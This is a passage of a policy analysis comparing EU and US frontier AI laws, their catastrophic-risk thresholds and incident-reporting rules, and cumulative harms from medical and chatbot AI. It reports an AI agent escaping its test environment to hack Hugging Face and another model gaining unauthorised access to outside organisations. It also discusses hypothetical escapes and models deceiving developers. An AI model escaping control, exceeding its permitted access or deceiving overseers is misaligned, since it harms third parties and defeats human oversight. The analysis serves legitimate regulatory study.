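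When outside evaluators take part, they test the model but do not have to judge whether the provider's tiers are sensible. The Code does not require a compliance audit either. The provider itself reviews, at least once a year, whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it.

The Code requires someone to give the company's board assurance about its risk management, with external assurance "as appropriate". In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of this part of the Code. The analysis found that the measure dividing up these responsibilities most needed clarification.

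### The Code's legal effect

Providers may follow the Code or demonstrate compliance in another appropriate way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Published accounts differ on whether following the Code creates a presumption of conformity, under which a provider is legally considered compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, a provider can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only the standard gives a presumption of conformity. European Parliament Research confirms this reading. It also reports that the Commission presents the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, which may explain some of the confusion about the Code's legal effect. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the European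 standards bodies to write any standards for general-purpose models.

A signatory that follows the Code has useful evidence that it complies with the Act, and the Commission must take the signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But the Commission could still find that the signatory had breached the Act. A provider that never signed can lawfully ignore the Code if it meets its duties by other means.

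When an early draft of the Code proposed external tests before release, The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not yet provide for such audits. A provider that has not signed the Code can still argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

### An audit triggered by reach

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. The Commission does not have to show first that a service is dangerous.

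On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Stanciuc (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security. "Systemic" is also the DSA's term for these risks, but they need not involve a model's most advanced capabilities.

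*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million EU users, more than three times the threshold. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and it is unclear how far the duties cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does not, an auditor might examine how ChatGPT selects news sources but not how it answers a suicidal teenager when it doesn't search the web.

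The DSA and the AI Act can rank the same two products in opposite ways. A harmless recipe platform with 50 million monthly users would need a DSA audit. A frontier model that could help make a weapon would not need one if only 500 laboratories used it, although it would probably be classified as having systemic risk under the AI Act. User numbers are a good way to find small harms that add up, but a poor way to estimate the worst harm a single user could cause.

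| | AI Act, systemic risk | DSA, very large services |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a service or model in | Advanced capabilities or equivalent impact | 45 million monthly EU users |
| Required outside check | None in the Act; independent evaluators under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | Independent audit every year |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force and enforceable | In force; ChatGPT's extra duties start by January 2027 |

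### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

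Two incidents in the summer had made the questions urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

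The next step could be formal proceedings. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that they might open that month or slip to January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies, so in early December the investigations were still only planned.

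The companies have a serious legal argument. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers quoted in October said the Act therefore does not cover the tests.

There are three possible replies:

- The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has certainly affected the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape from a simulation fits that definition badly.
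- The exemption ends when a model goes on the market. If either company was testing a model that it already sold in the EU, the exemption would be much harder to invoke.
- Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

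The third reply seems the most promising, because without it the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect. The reply is weaker for a model that never reaches the market, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Code covers the whole development process and provides for sandboxes around models, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that legislators exempted.

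If the lawyers are right, EU supervision of a model would largely begin when it is released. Both incidents showed that a model that can attack outside computers can do so before release.

The Commission's resources are another limit. The experts who drafted the safety chapter recommended in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission still faced criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

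### Is the definition too open?

The summer's incidents are a good argument for an open definition. Nobody is reported to have died in them, so a law that counted only mass deaths would hardly have applied. Under the EU definition, the Commission can consider whether the same capabilities could foreseeably cause wider damage. It can also address a new danger without waiting for Parliament and the Council to add it to a list.

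This flexibility leaves providers unsure whether they are covered. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to update this threshold, consider thresholds based on capabilities and set up a quick way for providers to contest the presumption. These changes would leave the definition itself just as open.

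Neither the EU AI Act nor the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice states how much remaining risk is too much. Suppose tests show that two companies' equally capable models can each guide a beginner through most of the steps in making a nerve agent. Under its own framework, one company treats this as unacceptable, while the other accepts it because a filter blocks most such requests. Auditors can measure what each model does and how often the filter fails, but they have no common limit for deciding which company is wrong.

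Common minimum tiers for the four specified risks would help more than a death threshold in Article 3(65), because a threshold would still require the evaluator to judge how likely the model was to cause that many deaths. The Commission could write the tiers into an updated Code of Practice and leave the legal definition open for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Providers could still refuse to sign the Code, but they would then have to explain to the AI Office why a lower standard was adequate.

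## Catastrophic risk in US frontier AI laws

Three US state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, define a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a single incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The EU did not set numerical thresholds for the most severe harm.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill, introduced on 23 July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* (2026).

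In all four, computing power and, for the heavier duties, money determine which developers the rules cover. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what those developers must look for and plan against. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would also set the limits of the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending.

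### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The July version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has six elements, and a catastrophic risk must meet all of them:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. It comes from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. That activity will "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property losses exceed $1 billion.
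5. The harm arises from a "single incident".
6. In that incident, the model does one of three listed things.

"Foreseeable and material" is the only element that deals with probability, and it contains no figure. The developer of the invented frontier model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to 10,000 deaths, might call that chance immaterial. A regulator could reply that a small chance of so many deaths is material, and the bill doesn't settle which reading is correct. The wording in a different Illinois bill, "foreseeable and non-trivial", probably set a lower bar.

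The definition covers models that the public never uses. Its reference to storage matters because a thief can copy a stored model. The EU AI Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so a developer may have to assess an unreleased model under California law while arguing that EU law doesn't yet apply to it.

A model can contribute materially to a harm without being its main cause. If a terrorist has a laboratory and a pathogen, solving the one production step that kept failing is surely a material contribution, whereas correcting the spelling in the terrorist's notes is not. In many real cases nobody will know whether the attack would have worked without the model, and the bill contains no test for deciding such cases.

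On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together toward "more than 50", so a gas attack that kills 10 people and seriously injures 41 is enough. Casualties and property losses are counted separately, so an attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold. None of the four texts includes "serious injury" in its list of definitions.

None of them defines "single incident" in that list either. In the federal bill, a comma before "arising from a single incident" suggests that the clause applies to casualties as well as property. The state laws have no comma there, so a lawyer could argue that the clause limits only property losses and that deaths may be added up across incidents. In its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied the clause to both. That is the better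 reading because the list of events is attached to the clause, so if the clause did not apply to deaths, they would not have to come from a listed event.

The three listed things are:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model acts with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
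- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the source, but not a competitor's chatbot. The bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, regardless of the number of deaths, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Its definition of property excludes lost share value.

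### How the texts differ

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in the same words, apart from how they print numbers. The definitions appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in a database of AI rules, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a common regulatory template. California's governor vetoed the first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024.

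| | FRONTIER Act, July version | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | California SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill, not law | California in force; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Vetoed |
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm |
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | "Mass casualties", no number |
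| Property | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | At least $500 million |
| Single incident | Required | Required | Not in the early version |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
| Kind of help | "Not publicly available", with "development or release" | "Expert-level", with "creation or release" | Makes the harm much easier to cause (early version) |
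| Unsupervised conduct | No meaningful "oversight or intervention" | No meaningful "oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Model acts autonomously (early version) |
| Incident reports due within | 72 hours | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |

The word "cyber" makes the largest practical difference. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious software, chooses the targets and directs the attack, which destroys $2 billion of equipment. Under the state laws, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so this attack would probably fall outside the definition because the gang is supervising the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attack would count if the software is a cyber weapon and the model's help was not publicly available. The bill's definitions do not include "cyber weapon", so a court would have to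 decide whether ordinary ransomware is one.

The tests for weapons help also produce different results. The state test, "expert-level", concerns how good the help is, while the federal test, "not publicly available", concerns how hard it is to get elsewhere. A simple but unpublished tip about a nerve agent could meet the federal test and fail the state one. Coaching based on published papers is harder to classify, because each fact is public but the coaching arguably is not. The Californian committee relied on this distinction when it compared a model with a search engine. A search engine finds documents about pathogens, whereas a model can combine them and guide the user through the work.

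California, New York and Illinois all define property as "tangible or intangible property". California and New York exclude lost share value in separate sections of their laws, while Illinois's definitions do not mention it.

### Where 50 and $1 billion came from

SB 1047 did not specify a number of casualties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes an early version that referred to weapons that cause "mass casualties" and to $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's autonomous crimes. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that the version the legislature passed kept both measures. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom mainly criticized the bill for selecting models by size and cost.

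By mid-2025, bills in New York and California included casualty thresholds. New York's original RAISE Act defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. In July 2025, SB 53 used almost the same thresholds of more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

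The Californian figure had fallen to 50 by 2 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the version from that date. Newsom signed the law on 29 September. New York's 2026 amendment, discussed in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, adopted California's wording and so halved New York's figure to 50. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act have the same numbers.

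California's legislators do not appear to have published how they arrived at either figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than ten ways amendments had narrowed the bill by September. The list does not mention lowering the figure from 100 to 50, which widened the bill.

A working group appointed by Newsom had advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that models add to what earlier technology already made possible. The committee used this idea to justify the list of events, arguing that each kind would once have required expert-level knowledge. That is a sensible reason for choosing those events, but it doesn't explain the limit on the number of people, because it would apply equally to 20 or 500.

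The figures also imply an exchange rate of $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, since a billion dollars is set against 50 people. The earlier figure of 100 people implied $10 million each. Britain's HSE also starts its limit for large accidents at 50 deaths, but it explained where its figure came from and attached a frequency to it. There is no sign that California borrowed from HSE.

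The harm figures may also be harder to change than the other thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it has no such duty for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the computing and money thresholds, partly to allow for inflation, but not the $1 billion property limit. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, so the limit would slowly become easier to reach.

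### Small thefts from millions of people

Suppose a frontier model, acting without supervision, steals $80 from each of 15 million people, for a total of $1.2 billion. Theft is on the list and the loss exceeds the limit, although no victim loses much.

Whether this theft is legally a catastrophe depends on how the model carries it out. Breaking into one payment company overnight and emptying the accounts is plainly a single incident. But if the model spends six months tricking account holders one at a time, a developer could argue that there were 15 million incidents of $80 each. The counterargument is that the model's whole unsupervised run is one incident, because the definition ties the incident to what the model does.

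The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have avoided this dispute. It covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and six months of similar thefts by one model are clearly a course of conduct. It also covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, so supervision by a gang would not have excluded the attack. The final law dropped both phrases. Legislators had a reason to keep unrelated errors from adding up to a catastrophe, but "scheme" and "course of conduct" would still have required a connection between the thefts.

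### An outbreak with delayed deaths

In this case a model helps an attacker engineer a virus. The attacker releases it once, and 12 people die in the first month and 4,000 over the next two years. None of the definitions sets a time limit, so all the deaths can count as arising from one release. A developer who assesses the risk beforehand should therefore estimate the harm from the whole outbreak.

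The definition is harder to apply when there are several releases. If the attacker releases the virus in three cities and 20 people die in each, no single release kills more than 50 people. But the definition refers to an incident "involving" a model that provides help, and the model may have helped only once. If incidents are counted by instances of help, there was one incident with 60 deaths.

All four texts require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. After 12 deaths in the outbreak, a developer might say that no such risk has materialised yet. Investigators may also need months to trace the virus to the attacker and then to the model. The reporting deadline does not help if the developer has no reason to connect its model with the outbreak.

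A bioweapon plot that an AI developer discovers before the weapon is used may not be reportable either. The Californian committee said that a developer must alert law enforcement at once if, for example, it detects that a model has helped to develop a bioweapon. However, SB 53's duty to alert an authority within 24 hours applies only to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An unused weapon has not harmed anyone, and if nobody stole the model and it neither escaped nor deceived its developer, the plot does not seem to fit any part of the definition of a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. A responsible company would presumably call the police anyway, but legislators could easily make the duty explicit.

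### A market crash

California's and New York's laws and the FRONTIER Act exclude losses in the value of equity from property loss. If thousands of AI trading agents reacted to the same false signal and reduced the value of shares by $2 trillion in an afternoon, none of that loss would count.

The exclusion is reasonable up to a point. A successful new model can cut its competitors' market value by billions of dollars without damaging anything, and if the exclusion didn't exist, the developer might have to count that loss as property damage. But the exclusion also covers much more harmful losses, such as the collapse of a pension fund's shareholdings.

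A crash could still destroy more than $1 billion of property under the definition, because bonds and bank deposits are not equity. But the crash would also have to involve one of the listed events. Trading agents that follow their instructions are not attacking computers, stealing or evading control, and making a bad trade is not a crime, so a crash they cause falls outside the definition even if the losses are in bonds.

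If a model causes the crash by hacking a stock exchange without supervision, the cyberattack is on the list, but only the qualifying losses count toward the limit. If shares lose $50 billion and the exchange spends $300 million replacing ruined equipment, the attack is still below the limit.

### An escape that hurts nobody

Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server during a company's internal work. The copy does nothing there, and engineers delete it two days later. The escape may show that a catastrophic risk exists, since evading control is on the list, but no catastrophe has happened because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

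Whether the developer must report it depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which differs more between the texts than the definition of catastrophic risk does:

| What happened | FRONTIER Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the learned values that make it work), alters them or copies them out | Reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
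| The developer loses control of the model | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the escape within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Under the state laws, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. All four texts can therefore require developers to report a critical safety incident that caused no harm, but under the state laws deception is the only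 such case.

California's reporting rule was broader in its July 2025 version, which made unauthorised access to a model's weights reportable in itself and loss of control reportable if it damaged property. The September committee analysis says that amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". SB 1047 would have been broader than the amended rule, requiring reports of specified events that increased the risk of critical harm, according to Inside Global Tech.

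The escape of an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is close to this case. SB 53 was already in force, but the escape was not reportable under it as a loss of control because no one died or was injured. It could have been reportable if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report.

The federal version is better suited to giving early warning. If spies copy a frontier model's weights, the government needs to know before somebody uses them to kill. However, the bill's definitions do not cover "loss of control". A cautious company might report every agent that runs for a few minutes after an engineer tells it to stop, and officials could miss a serious escape among hundreds of trivial reports. Defining the term would be a safer solution than requiring reports only after an injury.

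### For and against a number

A numerical threshold gives developers some certainty. They can focus their safety tests on mass-casualty weapons, large autonomous cyberattacks and models escaping human control, without having to guess whether a regulator will also treat biased answers as catastrophic. After an event, investigators can count the casualties and courts can check the count. The EU's definition of systemic risk does not give developers this certainty or provide a number that courts can check.

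The number also keeps the laws narrow, as their supporters intended. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in an interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, that the law was never meant to address every risk from AI. He pointed out that other bills deal with discrimination, job losses, deepfakes and scams. On this view, SB 53 should not be criticized for ignoring those harms, provided that legislators pass the other bills.

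The certainty is weaker before an event, when developers need it most. No test can show whether an attack with a model's help would kill 45 people or 55. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called SB 53's definition vague and objected that companies might be investigated for what a model could enable rather than what it had done. Some of its criticism was of earlier wording, but the terms "foreseeable", "material" and "materially contribute" leave similar room for argument. Its objection to hypothetical harm is less persuasive, because a law meant to prevent catastrophes has to apply before one happens.

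Causation can be just as uncertain after an event. An attacker may have used two models and several published papers, and had help from a skilled accomplice. New York's law expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible. This is fair to the developer, but it means that an exact death count will not establish whether the model contributed materially.

Any cut-off is arbitrary at the edge, but this one is harder to defend because the number of people it requires fell by half within weeks, with no published reason. The exact number matters little for biological weapons, since a successful attack could kill thousands. It matters more for cyberattacks, whose costs could easily fall on either side of $1 billion, though the single-incident clause may decide whether an attack qualifies regardless of the total losses. Restoring "scheme, or course of conduct"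 would do more to include serious attacks than lowering the limit from 50 people to 40, and developers would still have a number to plan around.

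## Many separate errors by one system

The harm from ordinary mistakes can add up, like the harm from the thefts of $80. Under medical device rules, a regulator considers what one wrong output could do to one patient, and under the US catastrophe definitions, a developer considers what could happen in a single incident. Neither the regulator nor the developer has to add up the harm from a system's separate errors.

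If hospitals use a product a thousand times as often, its expected harm grows a thousandfold, but its device class stays the same.

The hypothetical scan reader causes about ten deaths a year. If 100 hospitals share its million scans equally, each has a fatal error about once in ten years, and in a given year about 90 have none. A doctor who sees one missed tumour has little reason to suspect that the software is at fault.

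Human mistakes also add up, but a radiologist who tends to miss one kind of tumour endangers only their own patients, whereas every copy of the scan reader misses the same kind. The software's maker can, however, correct every copy at once if somebody notices the pattern.

### Recalls of medical AI

Recalls are one public record of faults in medical AI. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found recalls of 60 devices, or 6.3%. Some devices had several recalls, which brought the total to 182. The makers gave these main causes:

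| Cause | Recalls | Units covered |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delayed or lost functions | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

A recall for a diagnostic or measurement error covered about 8,600 units on average, so a single fault can be present in many places. The number of units does not measure how many patients were affected, because one unit may serve thousands of people or sit unused. The researchers did not count injuries.

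About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) also linked missing information on clinical studies to more recalls among 903 devices. Windecker and colleagues, who also examined 903 devices, found that 43 had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical study.

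These results suggest that better testing before sale would prevent some recalls, though none of the researchers could test that directly. Companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways.

The type of company mattered even more. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls and nearly 99% of the recalled units. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. A simpler explanation is that listed companies sell more copies, and a fault in a widely used product is more likely to be found. If so, many faults in less popular products remain undiscovered. The researchers did not adjust for the number of copies sold. They also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so their data would not include faults that makers corrected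 quietly.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 the health records company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers published the first well-known test of the model on patients by people outside the company. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this test and several later ones found the model poor at predicting which patients would develop sepsis.

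Researchers often measure this ability with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC in outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

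One likely reason is that the model treated an order for antibiotics as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the alert adds little.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same hospitals. This is a clear improvement, but the errors still add up. The researchers set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting:

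- The model missed about 2,960 of the 7,401 cases.
- Only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, which means roughly three to seven false alarms for each correct one.

The figures count errors, not injuries. Staff may have recognised sepsis in many of the missed patients without the software, and the researchers did not measure whether the model changed the number of deaths. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores for them. At one hospital these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

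The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many more patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. One test before sale would not reveal this kind of local error, so the researchers recommend that each hospital run its own validation.

By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the 2021 validation.

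### Medical advice from chatbots

Far more people use general chatbots than will ever be assessed by a sepsis model. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults, or about 85 million people, had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. If bad advice led to a dangerous delay in care for only one in 10,000 of them, that would be about 8,500 people a year. Each delay would be a separate incident under the US catastrophe definitions, and medical advice is not one of the listed events.

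The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one. The best evidence on whether chatbots help comes from a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Each participant named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group used their usual methods, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

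When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The fourth group did as well as the people using the models at choosing an action, and better at naming conditions.

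Much of the knowledge was lost in the conversations between participants and chatbots. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The chatbots also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

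All three models were old by December 2026. Researchers have tested newer ones since, but with different designs:

- Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. Chatbots that interviewed the user about symptoms were about 28% more accurate than one that let the user lead. The basic version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, itself no longer new, and no group went without AI.
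- Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 60 written cases to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, in 16 variations each (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but underrated 52% of emergencies overall. It told some patients with dangerous complications of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital.
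- *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test with 112 written psychiatric cases, in which one message contained every fact the chatbot needed.

Critics of the ChatGPT Health test objected that the test forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and discouraged it from asking questions. They gave part of the test to five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when the messages resembled those of real patients. All five models handled the diabetic emergency correctly.

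The newer models may well be better, but none of these tests compares people who use a new chatbot with people who don't, so they do not overturn Bean and colleagues' main result. That result is also limited because the participants were acting. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to type much.

The Gemini study points to a cheap improvement. If users leave things out, a chatbot can ask for them before it gives advice.

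### Mental-health crises

People also turn to chatbots when they are thinking of suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure meant about 1.2 million people a week, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported. By November 2026 the service had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If the share has stayed the same, the number is now:

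0.0015 × 1,200,000,000 = 1,800,000 people a week

The share is more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that its estimate could change materially as its methods improved. The weekly figures also can't be added up to get a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks.

This number measures exposure. It shows how many people in danger may be talking to the chatbot, and it would be just as large if ChatGPT were saving lives. Many of these people were presumably suicidal before they opened the app. To find the harm, a researcher would have to compare what happens to them with what would have happened otherwise:

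Harm caused = N × (r₁ − r₀)

N is the number of people exposed, r₁ is their rate of suicide when they use the chatbot, and r₀ is the rate for the same people without it. The result is negative if the chatbot helps. Suppose the two rates differ by one in 10,000 over a year for 1.8 million people. The chatbot would cause or prevent 180 deaths, depending on which rate is higher, and OpenAI's estimate doesn't show which.

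OpenAI also reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable responses in 91% of test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the remaining 9% cannot be used to estimate how many of the 1.8 million people get a bad response each week.

The safeguards are still a concern. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health showed its crisis message more often when a patient mentioned no method of suicide than when the patient described one, although a human counsellor would normally treat a specific method as a sign of greater danger. The cases were fictional, but a fault like this could affect a great many real conversations without producing any event that a regulator would call an incident.

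### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Total harm can be large even when no one is physically injured. Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered them to repay the full amount, often tens of thousands of euros, and drove many families into severe financial hardship. Parents with foreign backgrounds suffered most. The affair became public in 2018, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

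In the later years, the authority used software that scored claims for risk and helped decide which ones officials would check. One factor was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Officials wrote the repayment orders themselves, under a very strict reading of the law, and had begun doing so years before the software arrived. The 26,000 parents were therefore victims of the whole procedure, and it would be unfair to blame the software for every case. The software contributed by repeatedly sending the same kind of family to the same harsh officials.

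If the average order was for €30,000, the total was €780 million. Even a total of several billion euros would not have met the US definitions of a catastrophe, because the affair consisted of thousands of separate decisions over 14 years and included none of the listed events. Medical device classes would not apply either, because the software had no medical purpose.

The EU AI Act does better in one respect, because its list of high-risk uses includes benefits. A similar system would therefore have to meet the Act's requirements from December 2027. But its provider could assess it without an outside assessor, and the duties would be the same whether it served a town with 200 claimants or a whole country.

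### Counting the people affected

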